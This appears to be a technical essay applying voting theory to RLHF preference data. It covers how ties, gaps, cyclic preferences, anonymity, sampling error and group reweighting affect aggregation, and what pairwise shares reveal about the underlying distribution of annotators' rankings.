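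There are 6 linear orders, 13 weak orders and 19 partial orders on three responses. Ratings always give a weak order. Pairwise comparisons with a tie button may not give one, because "about the same" isn't transitive. Suppose an annotator notices a difference in quality only when it exceeds 1, and three responses have qualities of 0, 0.6 and 1.2. The annotator will call the first and second the same, and the second and third the same, but will prefer the third to the first. These answers are sensible, but they form a semiorder that isn't a weak order.

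A partial order also doesn't distinguish a pair the annotator judged a tie from a pair the annotator never saw, because it leaves both unordered. A dataset should record the two cases separately.

Whoever calculates pairwise shares has to decide how to count ties, and this choice can change the result. Suppose that 40 of the 45 annotators in Profile 1 with the ranking a b c see no difference between b and c, and that the interface now lets them say so. Then 40 people prefer b to c, 20 prefer c to b, and 40 report a tie. The comparisons with a do not change.

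| Treatment of the 40 ties | Share of b over c | Borda score of a | Borda score of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tie option; all 40 choose b | 80% | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| Drop the ties | 67% | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| Count each tie as half a win | 60% | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| No tie option; all 40 choose c | 40% | 1.10 | 0.85 |

Dropping ties keeps b ahead. Counting each tie as half a win for each response, as Halpern and colleagues suggest for Borda scores, puts a ahead. Dropping ties amounts to assuming that the tied annotators would split two to one, like those who stated a preference, while counting half-wins amounts to assuming that they would split evenly. An even split seems the better guess for people who report no difference. Both methods always put the same response ahead in a pairwise comparison, so a remains the Condorcet winner. But dropping ties exaggerates the margin, and Borda scores depend on margins.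 Xiao and colleagues assume strict preferences and say that any ties "can be resolved arbitrarily". In this example, arbitrary choices could put b's share over c anywhere between 40% and 80%.

Gaps can distort the results even more than ties, because annotators who were never asked to compare two responses may strongly prefer one, whereas those who report a tie have said they see little difference. Suppose that the annotators in Profile 1 only click on their favourite, so that a gets 55 clicks, b gets 35 and c gets 10. The 35 who chose b haven't compared a with c. If we count each gap as half a win, a's share over c is 72.5%, up from 55% in the full rankings, where all 35 prefer c. The Borda scores become 1.33 for a, 1.03 for b and 0.65 for c, which puts a well ahead, although b leads when the same people submit full rankings. Dropping the gaps doesn't help, as it raises a's share over c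 to 85%.

### Whether one person's answers form a ranking

So far, each annotator has had some kind of order to report. Some annotators might instead have cyclic preferences. These individual cycles differ from majority cycles, which can arise even when each voter's own preferences are consistent.

Cyclic preferences can show up only when the same annotator judges all three pairs in separate comparisons, because rankings and ratings cannot contain a cycle. Xiao and colleagues note that each comparison usually has at most one annotator, so most RLHF data contain little evidence about whether annotators have cyclic preferences.

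Psychologists have studied whether people's preferences are transitive for decades, mostly by asking them to choose between gambles. The main difficulty is that people change their minds. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, illustrate this with an academic who teaches in three buildings during the week and meets a student at one of three places, A, B or C. Given two of these places, she picks the one closer to where she has just taught. Over time she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Her choices look cyclic, but on any given day she ranks the places by distance, so her choices over the week resemble the votes of three people whose rankings produce a majority cycle.

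Regenwetter and colleagues therefore assume that a person may hold different rankings at different moments. The chance of choosing x over y is then the total probability of the rankings that put x above y. This still limits what the person can do. Write P(x, y) for the chance of choosing x over y. The rankings with x above y and those with y above z must overlap by at least P(x, y) + P(y, z) − 1, and every ranking in the overlap puts x above z. Hence

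P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

The academic only just satisfies this condition, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C only 70% of the time would violate it, even though their majority choices fit the ranking A, B, C.

To test the model, the researchers recruited 18 undergraduates without any screening. Each student saw three sets of five gambles and chose between the gambles in all 10 pairs of each set, 20 times per pair. Each student made 818 choices, including practice rounds and distractors. The gambles were modelled on ones that Amos Tversky had used in 1969 to produce intransitive choices. The experiment produced 54 datasets, one per student per set. According to the table of results, 18 of these fell outside the limits, but only two did so by a statistically significant amount, both from the same student. At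 the 5% level, chance alone could produce two or three such results.

This is good evidence against stable cycles, but it doesn't show that people have a ranking in mind whenever they choose. Someone who flips a coin every time also passes the test, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is well below 1. One dataset passed even though 55 of its 200 triples of choices were cyclic, slightly more than the roughly 50 that coin flips would give. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, a published comment on the study, Birnbaum (2011) points out that the study assumes people draw a ranking at random on each choice. If they do, three answers from one sitting can come from three different rankings, and an analyst who treats them as a single ballot may find a cycle.

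Ranyard and Taylor read the gambling data differently. In *intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, they review six replications of Tversky's task and find that many individuals predictably violate *weak stochastic transitivity*. This condition requires that someone who chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, also chooses x over z at least half the time. The academic with three classrooms violates it too, so a violation alone doesn't show that a person's preferences are cyclic at any one moment. The dispute is partly about whether shifting between rankings should count as intransitivity.

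There appears to be no comparable study of people comparing language-model outputs. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) comes closest in method. It proposes checking how consistent annotators of text are by looking for cycles in triples they have already judged, which costs less than asking them to repeat comparisons. It also warns that a cycle may only mean that the annotator judged different pairs by different criteria. Other work has cycles from other sources:

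- *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) counts cycles in judgments by language models that act as evaluators.
- *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) builds cycles on purpose, by comparing one pair of responses on honesty, for instance, and the next on helpfulness.
- *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that cycles in a model's own repeated choices can come from a mixture of consistent orderings, much like the academic's.

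The results for gambles may not carry over to responses. Responses can differ in many more ways than gambles, which differ only in prize and probability, so an annotator has more chances to switch criteria. A proper test would take a lot of each annotator's time, since comparing every pair of five responses over 20 rounds takes 200 comparisons, and reading two responses takes longer than reading two gambles. The test should also include a tie button. Regenwetter and colleagues advise against forced choices in future tests, because people who are indifferent have to answer anyway. An annotator who sees no difference among three responses and picks at random from each pair will produce a cycle one time in four.

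### What a ranking leaves out

Even a perfectly consistent ranking doesn't record how much better one response is than another. Suppose 100 annotators read two answers, a and b, to a question about cold remedies. Sixty slightly prefer a, which is shorter, and rate a at 7 out of 10 and b at 6. The other 40 have a medical condition that makes a's advice dangerous, and they rate a at 2 and b at 9. The average rating is 5.0 for a and 7.2 for b, but a wins the vote by 60 to 40.

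Now suppose that a's advice is safe for everyone and that the 40 prefer b only for its tone, so they give a 8 and b 9. The average for a rises to 7.4, ahead of b's. Every annotator's ranking is the same as before, so a rule that uses only rankings must return the same result in both cases. In the first case, that result may be an answer that does much more harm than good. Voting theorists call the information in rankings **ordinal** and information about the strength of preferences **cardinal**.

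Recent datasets recover part of the missing information with labels such as "much better". These labels seem to mean something. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who repeated a comparison chose the same side 73.9% of the time if they had first answered "much better", and 58.6% if they had answered "slightly better". *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* favours ratings, arguing that a choice between two responses hides differences that ratings preserve. But adding up ratings requires one person's point to be worth as much as another's. If some annotators habitually use the ends of the scale and others stay near the middle, the first group has more influence on the average, whether or not they care more.

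## From a list of rankings to a distribution over rankings

An aggregation rule needs a description of all the annotators, and a ranking describes only one. Voting theory starts with a list of named ballots and reduces it in two steps, first to the number of voters who hold each ranking and then to the share of voters who hold it. Each step discards information, and whether that matters depends on the rule and on what the developer wants to know about the annotators.

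### Names, counts and shares

Profile 1 starts as a spreadsheet with 100 rows. Annotator 1 ranks the responses a b c, annotator 2 ranks them b c a, and so on. A rule satisfies **anonymity** if its result stays the same whenever annotators exchange ballots. For such a rule, we can replace the spreadsheet with four counts: 45 for a b c, 10 for a c b, 35 for b c a and 10 for c b a. About 6 × 10⁴⁸ different spreadsheets have these counts, and an anonymous rule returns the same result for all of them. Plurality rule and Borda are anonymous, but a rule that counts an expert's ballot twice is not.

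A rule satisfies **homogeneity** if copying the whole electorate any number of times doesn't change the result. The counts in Profile 1 are five copies of 9, 2, 7 and 2, so a homogeneous rule must return the same result for 20 annotators as for 100. Since only the proportions matter, we can divide each count by the total to get the preference distribution, which is 45%, 10%, 35% and 10%.

A rule proposed by Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) violates homogeneity. It elects the candidate that needs the fewest swaps of adjacent candidates in the voters' rankings to become a Condorcet winner. *Distance rationalization of social rules* (2016) gives an example from Peter Fishburn with seven voters and eight candidates. One voter ranks seven of the candidates in the order a₁ to a₇, and the other six voters each use a different rotation of that order. Every voter puts the eighth candidate, x, in fifth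 place.

- *With seven voters*, x loses to each rival by 3 votes to 4. It needs one more vote against each of the seven, which takes 7 swaps. Candidate a₁ needs 3 more votes against a₇, 2 against a₆ and 1 against a₅, for a total of 6 swaps. The other rotated candidates are in the same position, so x loses.
- *With three copies of each voter*, a majority is 11 of 21. Candidate x has 9 votes against each rival and needs 2 more, which takes 14 swaps. Candidate a₁ now needs 8, 5 and 2 more votes, or at least 15 swaps, so x wins.

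The result changes because votes come in whole numbers. The smallest majority is 57% of seven voters but only 52% of 21.

Dodgson's rule is unusual. Hadjibeyli and Wilson (2016), in *Distance rationalization of anonymous and homogeneous voting rules*, observe that all rules in practical use, and most of those in the research literature, are both anonymous and homogeneous. They also point out that a rule can be defined in terms of shares alone if and only if it has both properties.

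### The space of possible distributions

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, use shares from the start. For a set A of m candidates, they define a **fractional preference profile** R as a probability distribution, with rational values, over the linear orders of A. R(≻) is the fraction of voters with the ranking ≻. If we list the six rankings alphabetically, as abc, acb, bac, bca, cab and cba, Profile 1 is

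R = (0.45, 0.10, 0, 0.35, 0, 0.10).

We can think of R as a point in a space with one coordinate per ranking. The coordinates can't be negative and must sum to one, so the point lies in a **simplex**. The simplex is a line segment for two rankings, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. Each corner represents an electorate in which everyone has the same ranking. Since the last share follows from the others, the simplex has m! − 1 dimensions, which is 5 for three responses, 23 for four and 362,879 for nine.

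A finite group of voters can produce only some of these points. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (2012) notes that with n voters, every coordinate must be a multiple of 1/n. If 100 annotators rank nine responses, at least 362,780 of the 362,880 possible rankings have a share of zero. The distribution is little more than a list of the ballots and gives almost no information about which other rankings the next annotator might submit. Each pairwise share, by contrast, still uses all 100 ballots.

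We often want the distribution for a shorter list of candidates, for instance after finding that one response contains an error. Brandl and colleagues obtain it by adding up shares. For a subset B of the candidates, the **restriction** of R to B is

R|_B(≻) = Σ R(≻′),

where the sum runs over all rankings ≻′ of A that put the members of B in the order ≻. If we remove d from a list of four responses, the rankings d a b c, a d b c, a b d c and a b c d all become a b c, so their shares add up to the new share of a b c. Restricting Profile 1 to a and b gives 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55 for a above b. A pairwise share is therefore the restriction of the distribution to two candidates.

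The full distribution can't be recovered from the restricted one, because the 45% who rank a b c may have put d anywhere. Restriction also assumes that removing a response doesn't change how people order the rest. Deleting d from existing ballots keeps that order, but asking the same annotators again without d may give a different distribution, because a mediocre answer can look better beside a bad one.

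### Counting voters instead

Hadjibeyli and Wilson trace this way of describing an electorate back at least to H. P. Young, whose papers on the subject date from the 1970s, and credit Donald Saari with developing and popularising it. Saari uses "profile" for the distribution itself in some of his work, but in *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes* (1999) a profile gives the number of voters of each of six types, so (0, 5, 0, 3, 4, 0) describes 12 people.

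Treating electorates as points lets Saari add and subtract them. He splits every three-candidate profile into several components, including the Condorcet component, which causes all majority cycles. This component adds the same number of voters to each of a b c, b c a and c a b, and subtracts that number from each of the other three rankings. In Profile 1 the number is 10. Subtracting the component makes one count negative, so Saari adds equal numbers of voters to all six rankings. The difference between the Borda totals of a and b stays the same, but a's 10-vote win over b becomes a 10-vote loss. Saari argues that the component treats all three candidates alike and so should cancel out, which would make b the rightful winner. A supporter of Condorcet's approach can reply that real annotators cast those ballots and that the majorities in a cycle are also real.

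In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026), Brandl and Brandt transfer the 2015 results to electorates with a whole number of voters, which makes the results easier to compare with other work. The notation no longer guarantees homogeneity, so they have to state it as a condition. They leave open whether their main theorem would hold without it. The theorem is about maximal lotteries, a rule that returns a lottery that no other lottery beats by average majority margin.

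Whole-number counts also matter for ties. An odd number of voters with strict rankings can't split evenly between two candidates, and Brandl and Brandt note that there is always exactly one maximal lottery when the number of voters is odd. Shares may not show whether the number is odd or even, since a 60–40 split may come from five annotators or ten.

The two frameworks also differ in how easily ties break. With shares, Brandl and colleagues require *decisiveness*, meaning that every tied distribution has others arbitrarily close to it that give a single result. With counts, Brandl and Brandt require *resolvability*, meaning that adding one suitable voter can break any tie. Every counted rule that meets their conditions gives a rule on shares, but not every rule on shares comes from such a counted rule. Their counterexample depends on the smallest electorate that could have produced the given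 shares. If its size is divisible by three, the rule picks all candidates with equal probability. Otherwise, all possible lotteries tie. Distributions of the first kind lie arbitrarily close to every other distribution, so the rule is decisive. But neither 100 nor 101 is divisible by three, so adding one voter to an electorate of 100 can't break the tie. This artificial rule shows that a small change in shares may require many new voters.

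### How well annotation data fit

Developers usually drop annotators' identities before training. Halpern and colleagues observe that standard methods treat annotators as interchangeable, and the Bradley–Terry loss has no term for who made each choice. But anonymity in voting theory keeps every ballot whole, and nobody can rebuild the ballots from separate comparisons without identifiers. The records "a over b", "b over c" and "a over c" may come from one person or from three. A random code for each annotator would show which comparisons came from the same person without revealing anyone's name.

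Developers also need identifiers to give each annotator an equal say. If one person answers 500 comparisons and another answers 50, a pooled dataset gives the first person ten times the influence. Homogeneity doesn't justify this weighting, because it applies only when every annotator is copied the same number of times.

The number of annotators often varies between prompts. Using shares puts a prompt judged by 20 people on the same scale as one judged by 100, but leaves out how many people judged each. A homogeneous rule must pick the same winner for a 55–45 split among 100 people as for a 5,500–4,500 split among 10,000, though only the larger group gives much reason for confidence that another sample would have the same majority.

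Reward-model training is not fully homogeneous either. Copying every comparison multiplies the Bradley–Terry loss by a constant, which does not change the best scores. But if training also includes a fixed penalty on large scores, the penalty matters less as the data grow. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one of two responses, and the penalty is half the sum of the squared scores. The preferred response leads by 0.34 points with 10 annotators and by 0.40 with 100, compared with 0.41 without a penalty. The order is the same, but the larger lead pushes the language model harder towards that response. In a reward model shared across prompts, the order can change too, because a prompt with 300 comparisons has 100 times the weight of a prompt with three.

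The best reason to use a distribution is that developers care about more people than the annotators they hired. Shares that exactly describe the rankings of 100 annotators become estimates when they are applied to a larger population.

### What a randomly drawn annotator would say

So far, 45% for a b c has meant that 45 of these 100 people hold that ranking. Halpern and colleagues instead treat labels as samples from a target population of annotators. A ranking's share is then the probability that a person drawn at random from that population holds it.

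Both meanings can occur in the same paper. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) defines the population as the individuals who report preferences in the dataset, but its first theorem uses the probability that a person picked uniformly "from society" prefers one statement to another. The algebra is the same, but a's 55% share over b is exact if the population is the 100 annotators and only an estimate if it is society.

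Suppose that a developer draws n annotators at random from a large population in which a share p prefer a to b. The standard error of the observed share is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.55 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.0497, or about 5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 45% to 65%, so the data are compatible with a majority for b. An interval centered on 55% excludes 50% only if it extends less than 5 points either way, which requires about 380 annotators. If the true share is 55%, a sample of that size has only about a half chance of excluding 50%, because the observed share must be 55% or more. An 80% chance requires nearly 800 annotators.

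A random sample can also produce the wrong Condorcet winner. If the population matched Profile 1 exactly, b would beat a in about 13% of samples of 100 annotators, and the two would tie in another 5%. The Borda winner is no more certain, because b's 0.15-point lead has a standard error of 0.15, and it would take about 400 annotators for the 95% interval to exclude a tie. So although the two rules disagree for these 100 annotators, they may agree for the population the annotators came from.

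Most annotation datasets have far fewer than 100 judgments per pair. With 25 people, the standard error of a share near 50% is 10 points. With one annotator, the observed share can only be 0% or 100%, so the developer has to combine judgments from many prompts to learn anything about the population.

The formula assumes random sampling and covers only the error due to chance, but developers mostly recruit people who have signed up for online work. Hiring 40,000 annotators from one platform would give a very precise estimate of the opinions on that platform. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* lists two relevant choices that a developer must make: whether to select annotators randomly or representatively, and whether to remove those who give too many unexpected responses. Removal can also distort the distribution. The 10 annotators in Profile 1 who rank c b a disagree with the majority on every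 pair. If a quality check removed them as careless, a's share over b would rise from 55% to 61%. This would be an improvement if they had clicked at random, but it would exclude a real minority if they had answered sincerely.

### Mixing groups in different proportions

If recruitment over-represents one group in the sample, a developer who knows each annotator's group can correct the groups' shares. Suppose the annotators in Profile 1 come from two groups of 50.

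| Ranking | Group 1 | Group 2 | Mixed 50:50 (Profile 1) | Mixed 40:60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a b c | 90% | 0% | 45% | 36% |
| a c b | 0% | 20% | 10% | 12% |
| b c a | 0% | 70% | 35% | 42% |
| c b a | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of a over b | 90% | 20% | 55% | 48% |

If Group 1 makes up only 40% of the target population, each of its annotators should count as 0.8 of a person and each annotator in Group 2 as 1.2. The weighted share who prefer a to b is then 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 20% = 48%. No annotator's ranking has changed, but b now beats a by 52 to 48 and c by 78 to 22, so b replaces a as the Condorcet winner.

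Brandl and colleagues describe such mixtures with the formula R = λR′ + (1 − λ)R″, where R′ and R″ are the groups' distributions and λ is the weight of the first. Each pairwise share is averaged with the same weights, so a response that is the Condorcet winner in both groups is also the Condorcet winner in the mixture, whatever the weights. Here Group 1 favours a and Group 2 favours b, so the result depends on the weights. Response a is the Condorcet winner when Group 1's weight is above 43%, and it has the highest Borda score when that weight is above 58%. The two rules therefore pick different responses only between 43% and 58%.

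Hadjibeyli and Wilson measure the distance between two electorates' distributions as the smallest share of voters who would have to change their rankings to turn one into the other. The correction is small by this measure, since the distance between the 50:50 and 40:60 mixtures is 9%. Moving ten points of weight from one group to the other has the same effect as replacing nine of the 100 ballots, which is enough to change the Condorcet winner because a's majority was narrow.

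Group labels can also reduce the sampling error. If a developer recruits 50 people at random from each group, the balance between the groups can't vary by chance, so only the variation within them contributes to the error. The standard error of a's share in the 50:50 mixture falls from 5.0 points to 3.5 with no additional annotators, though that still isn't enough to exclude a tie.

Reweighting breaks anonymity among the annotators, since swapping ballots between a member of Group 1 and a member of Group 2 now changes the result. It can still treat the people in the target population equally. Annotators from an underrepresented group get more weight because each represents more people.

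### What anonymity discards

Anonymous distributions for separate prompts don't show whether the same people are repeatedly outvoted. Suppose annotators split 60–40 on each of ten prompts, and the majority's choice wins every time. If opinions on the prompts are unrelated, an annotator is outvoted four times out of ten on average, and only about one in 10,000 is outvoted every time. But if the same 40 percent are in the minority on all ten, they never get the response they prefer. The ten distributions are identical in both cases, so a developer can tell the cases apart only by linking each person's answers across prompts.

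Concern for minority groups is a large part of the case for keeping labels that show which person or group gave each ranking. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF can give too little weight to minority groups, and note that several researchers now call for collecting preferences by group or individual instead of pooling them anonymously. One of their own proposals is to maximise average welfare while limiting how much any person or group may lose. A developer can't check that limit without knowing whose preferences the model fails to meet.

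Some information about groups survives in pooled data. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) shows that pairwise comparisons alone determine which population distributions of evaluators are feasible, and uses this to make a model's behaviour roughly proportional to the support for different views. This helps when nobody recorded group labels, or when collecting them would invade privacy. But the method estimates how common each preference is, not whether the people who hold it share a country or a religion. A developer therefore can't use it to correct a sample that contains too many people from one country.

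There are also good arguments for anonymity. Equal treatment is a reasonable default for a public vote, and labels make it possible to favour some people over others. Categories such as nationality are also crude. In the example above, the 10% of each group who rank c b a have more in common with each other than with the rest of their own group. Finer categories contain fewer people each. If a developer divides 100 annotators into 20 groups of five, the standard error of a share near 50% within a group is about 22 percentage points, so weighting those groups may add more error than it removes.

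Labels also don't determine what the weights should be. A developer might weight each group by its population, how often it uses the model, or how much the model's answers affect it, and each choice can produce a different winner. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting individual preferences leaves open how to combine them.

These objections mostly concern how a developer uses labels. Apart from privacy, they are weak reasons for not recording labels, because removing labels from a dataset takes one line of code and nobody can reliably restore them afterwards. A sensible compromise is to store a random code for each annotator and any group information they agree to share, and to publish the unweighted distribution beside any weighted one. Readers could then see whether the winner depends on the weights.

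## What pairwise comparisons reveal about the distribution

Knowing who gave which answer helps only if some annotators judge several pairs of the same responses. Ge, Halpern and colleagues observe in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) that without identifiers, each voter may contribute only one usable comparison. A developer with such data learns only the pairwise shares of the preference distribution. Most of the alignment methods that Halpern and colleagues survey use only these shares anyway. Hiring more annotators doesn't reveal the full distribution, because even exact shares don't determine how many people hold each ranking.

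### Two populations with the same pairwise shares

The distribution over rankings of three responses has five free numbers, but three responses form only three pairs, so the pairwise shares leave two free numbers undetermined. The count of undetermined numbers grows quickly as responses are added.

| Candidates | Free numbers in the distribution | Pairwise shares |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 23 | 6 |
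| 5 | 119 | 10 |
| 9 | 362,879 | 36 |

Profile 2 is a second group of 100 annotators who rank the same three responses as in Profile 1.

| Ranking | Profile 1 | Profile 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a b c | 45 | 35 |
| a c b | 10 | 0 |
| b a c | 0 | 20 |
| b c a | 35 | 25 |
| c a b | 0 | 20 |
| c b a | 10 | 0 |

In Profile 2, 55% of annotators prefer a to b (35 rank a b c and 20 rank c a b), 55% prefer a to c (35 rank a b c and 20 rank b a c), and 80% prefer b to c (35 rank a b c, 20 rank b a c and 25 rank b c a). All three shares are the same as in Profile 1. But the first places for a, b and c change from 55, 35 and 10 in Profile 1 to 35, 45 and 20 in Profile 2, so plurality rule elects a in Profile 1 and b in Profile 2.

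The two profiles have the same pairwise shares because a ranking and its reverse cancel out. Two annotators with the rankings a b c and c b a cast one vote each way on every pair, as do two with a c b and b c a, or two with b a c and c a b. We can therefore replace two annotators who have opposite rankings with another two who do, without changing any pairwise share. To get from Profile 1 to Profile 2, we remove 10 annotators from each of a b c, c b a, a c b and b c a, and add 20 to each of b a c and c a b.

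These exchanges also show how much each response's number of first places can vary. To lower a's count, we have to remove annotators who rank c b a or a c b, along with their opposites, and Profile 1 has only 10 annotators with each of those two rankings. Response a can therefore lose at most 20 of its 55 first places. It can't gain any, because that would require removing annotators who rank b a c or c a b, and there are none. Similar reasoning puts b between 25 and 45 first places and c between 0 and 20. The pairwise shares therefore rule out a plurality win for c but not for b.

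With four or more responses, the pairwise shares also don't show which preferences go together. Suppose that a and c are concise while b and d are detailed. In one population, half the annotators rank the responses a b c d and half rank them b a d c. In another, half rank them a b d c and half b a c d. Both populations have the same pairwise shares, because annotators split evenly between a and b and between c and d, and everyone prefers a and b to c and d. But in the first population, the people who prefer the concise a to b also prefer the concise c to d, which suggests a lasting difference in taste. In the second, the people who prefer a to b prefer the detailed d to c. A developer deciding whether to offer users a "concise" setting would want to know which population they had, but couldn't learn this from the pairwise shares.

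### Shares that no population of rankings could produce

Pairwise shares can sometimes show that annotators' answers don't come from rankings at all. Consider three statements: a is better than b, b is better than c, and c is better than a. An annotator with a ranking can agree with at most two of them, because all three together form a cycle. The average number of statements that annotators agree with is therefore at most two. This average is the sum of the three pairwise shares, so

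P(a ≻ b) + P(b ≻ c) + P(c ≻ a) ≤ 2.

This is equivalent to the condition Regenwetter and colleagues applied to one person's repeated choices, because P(c ≻ a) equals 1 − P(a ≻ c). An annotator with a ranking must also agree with at least one of the statements, so the sum can't be below 1.

| Data | Three shares | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Profile 1 or Profile 2 | 55%, 80%, 45% | 1.80 |
| Condorcet cycle with three equal groups | 66.7%, 66.7%, 66.7% | 2.00 |
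| Three shares of 75% | 75%, 75%, 75% | 2.25 |

In the Condorcet cycle, every annotator agrees with exactly two of the three majority preferences. Three groups with consistent rankings cannot produce a stronger cycle with equal majorities, and no population of rankings could produce a cycle with three majorities of 75%.

We can picture the test as a cube with one axis for each pair's share. Six of its corners are the rankings, and the other two, which are opposite each other, are the cycles. A population's pairwise shares are an average of the six ranking corners, weighted by how many people hold each ranking. The possible shares therefore fill the cube except for a piece cut off at each cyclic corner. These two pieces take up a third of the cube, so three shares picked at random would pass the test two times out of three.

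The same construction works for any number of candidates. It produces a polytope, a shape with flat faces in any number of dimensions, that has one corner for each ranking. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues, 2017) calls this the **linear order polytope**, and it is also known as the linear ordering polytope. A set of pairwise shares can come from a population of rankings if and only if it lies in this polytope.

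The triangle condition also limits what a developer can infer about a pair that nobody compared. If 55% of annotators prefer a to b and 80% prefer b to c, the share who prefer a to c could be anything from 35% to 100%, so either response could have the majority. A model can narrow this range by adding assumptions, but the data still matter. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) finds that learning efficiency depends on both the size of the margins and how well the comparisons connect the responses.

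### Six or more candidates

With three candidates, the polytope has eight faces. Six keep the three shares between 0% and 100%, and the other two are triangle conditions. Each pair of candidates adds two faces of the first kind, and each triple adds two of the second. Five candidates have 10 pairs and 10 triples, which gives 40 faces, the total that Doignon and Rexhep list. Checking every triple is therefore enough for up to five candidates.

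With more than five candidates, pairs and triples no longer account for all the polytope's faces. Six candidates have 15 pairs and 20 triples, which account for 70 of the 910 faces. For seven candidates, pairs and triples account for 112 of 87,472. For eight, Davis-Stober and colleagues report at least 488,602,996 faces and know of no complete list.

Pairwise shares can pass the triangle test even when no set of rankings could produce them. For example, suppose there are six responses, a₁, a₂, a₃, b₁, b₂ and b₃. Every annotator prefers each b to the two a's with a different number, and annotators split evenly on every other pair. All 20 triples pass the test. But an annotator who ranks a₁ above b₁ must also rank b₂ above a₁ and b₁ above a₂. Their order is then b₂, a₁, b₁, a₂, so they rank b₂ above a₂, and for the same reason they rank b₃ above a₃. Each annotator can therefore rank an a above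 the b with the same number at most once, so the shares who do so for the three numbers can sum to at most 100%. In this example each share is 50%, so they sum to 150%, which is impossible if the shares come from rankings.

Doignon and Saito (2022) report in *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* that Peter Fishburn and Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1989 that no finite set of simple conditions is sufficient for every number of candidates. They recommend Fishburn's 1992 survey as the classic account of the problem.

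Davis-Stober and colleagues avoid listing the faces. They treat a ranking as a route through a network, from an empty list to a complete one, adding one candidate at a time. A population is then a flow of people along these routes, and the share who prefer a to b is the total flow on the links that add a before b. A computer can check whether any flow produces the observed shares. With eight candidates, the network has 1,024 links, and the main requirement is that no link has a negative flow. The number of links more than doubles with each new candidate, so this method also becomes computationally demanding, but it is practical for the short lists of responses that annotators usually compare.

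### Majority patterns

All these tests depend on the size of the majorities. They cannot work if a developer records only which response wins each pair, because voters with consistent rankings can produce any pattern of majority wins, as David McGarvey proved in 1953.

His proof uses two voters for each pair of candidates. If x is supposed to beat y, one voter ranks x first, y second and the remaining candidates below them in some order. The other voter ranks the remaining candidates in the opposite order, followed by x and then y. Both voters prefer x to y, and their preferences cancel out on every other pair. Repeating this for all pairs of m candidates produces the desired pattern with m(m − 1) voters. For a cycle of three responses, this gives six voters, two for each of the rankings a b c, b c a and c a b, which is the Condorcet cycle again.

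In McGarvey's construction, each winner's share is only 1/2 + 1/(m(m − 1)), which is 67% for three candidates and 51.4% for nine. Other populations can have larger majorities. In a ring of k responses, where each beats the next, a consistent annotator can agree with at most k − 1 of the k results. Consistent annotators can therefore produce a ring of nine responses in which every majority is 89%, but not a ring of three in which every majority is 75%.

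### When a failed test is misleading

A failed test shows that annotators lack rankings only if the shares are accurate and describe the same population. Suppose the population is exactly the Condorcet cycle, and a developer asks a separate random sample of 100 people about each pair. The sum of the three observed shares has a standard error of 0.08, so it exceeds the limit of 2 nearly half the time, even though everyone has a ranking. Three observed shares of 75% would be strong evidence against rankings, because their sum of 2.25 is three standard errors above the limit. But with 20 people per pair, a sum of 2.25 or more would occur by chance about one time in ten. Davis-Stober and colleagues point out that testing such models properly requires statistical methods designed for inequality constraints.

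A larger sample doesn't help if different kinds of people answer different pairs. Profile 1 was made up of two groups of 50. In Group 1, 90% prefer a to b and 90% prefer b to c, while in Group 2, 80% prefer c to a. If Group 1 answers the first two questions and Group 2 the third, the sum is 2.60, even though everyone in both groups has a ranking and the sum for the combined population is 1.80. This could easily happen on an annotation platform where a batch of comparisons goes to whoever is online. The mismatch can also make inconsistent answers look consistent.

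Assigning pairs to annotators at random prevents this kind of error. Having the same people answer all three questions is better still, because each person with a ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements, so sampling error can't push the average number of agreements above 2. If the average is 2.25, at least 25% of the annotators must have given cyclic answers, since only a cyclic annotator can agree with all three statements. Those annotators might still have changed their minds between questions, but a difference between samples can't be the cause.

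### Two comparisons from each annotator

Asking the same annotators for more than one comparison also reveals differences that separate comparisons don't show. Suppose each annotator compares a with b and then a with c.

| Annotator's answers | Profile 1 | Profile 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers a both times | 55% | 35% |
| Prefers a to b, but c to a | 0% | 20% |
| Prefers b to a, but a to c | 0% | 20% |
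| Prefers the other response both times | 45% | 25% |

In both profiles, 55% of people prefer a in each question taken separately. The combined answers are very different, because in Profile 1 everyone who prefers a to one response also prefers it to the other. A developer who knew that one of the two profiles was correct could ask a random sample of 100 people both questions and choose Profile 1 if more than 45% picked a both times. This method would choose the wrong profile only about 2% of the time.

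With three responses, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the whole distribution. Someone who ranks the responses a b c prefers b to c but doesn't rank b first. Everyone else who prefers b to c does rank b first. Hence

share of a b c = share who prefer b to c − share who rank b first.

This gives 80% − 35% = 45% for Profile 1 and 80% − 45% = 35% for Profile 2. The same formula works for the other five rankings if the letters are changed. The first-place shares come from people who answer two comparisons involving the same response, such as the 55% and 35% who choose a both times.

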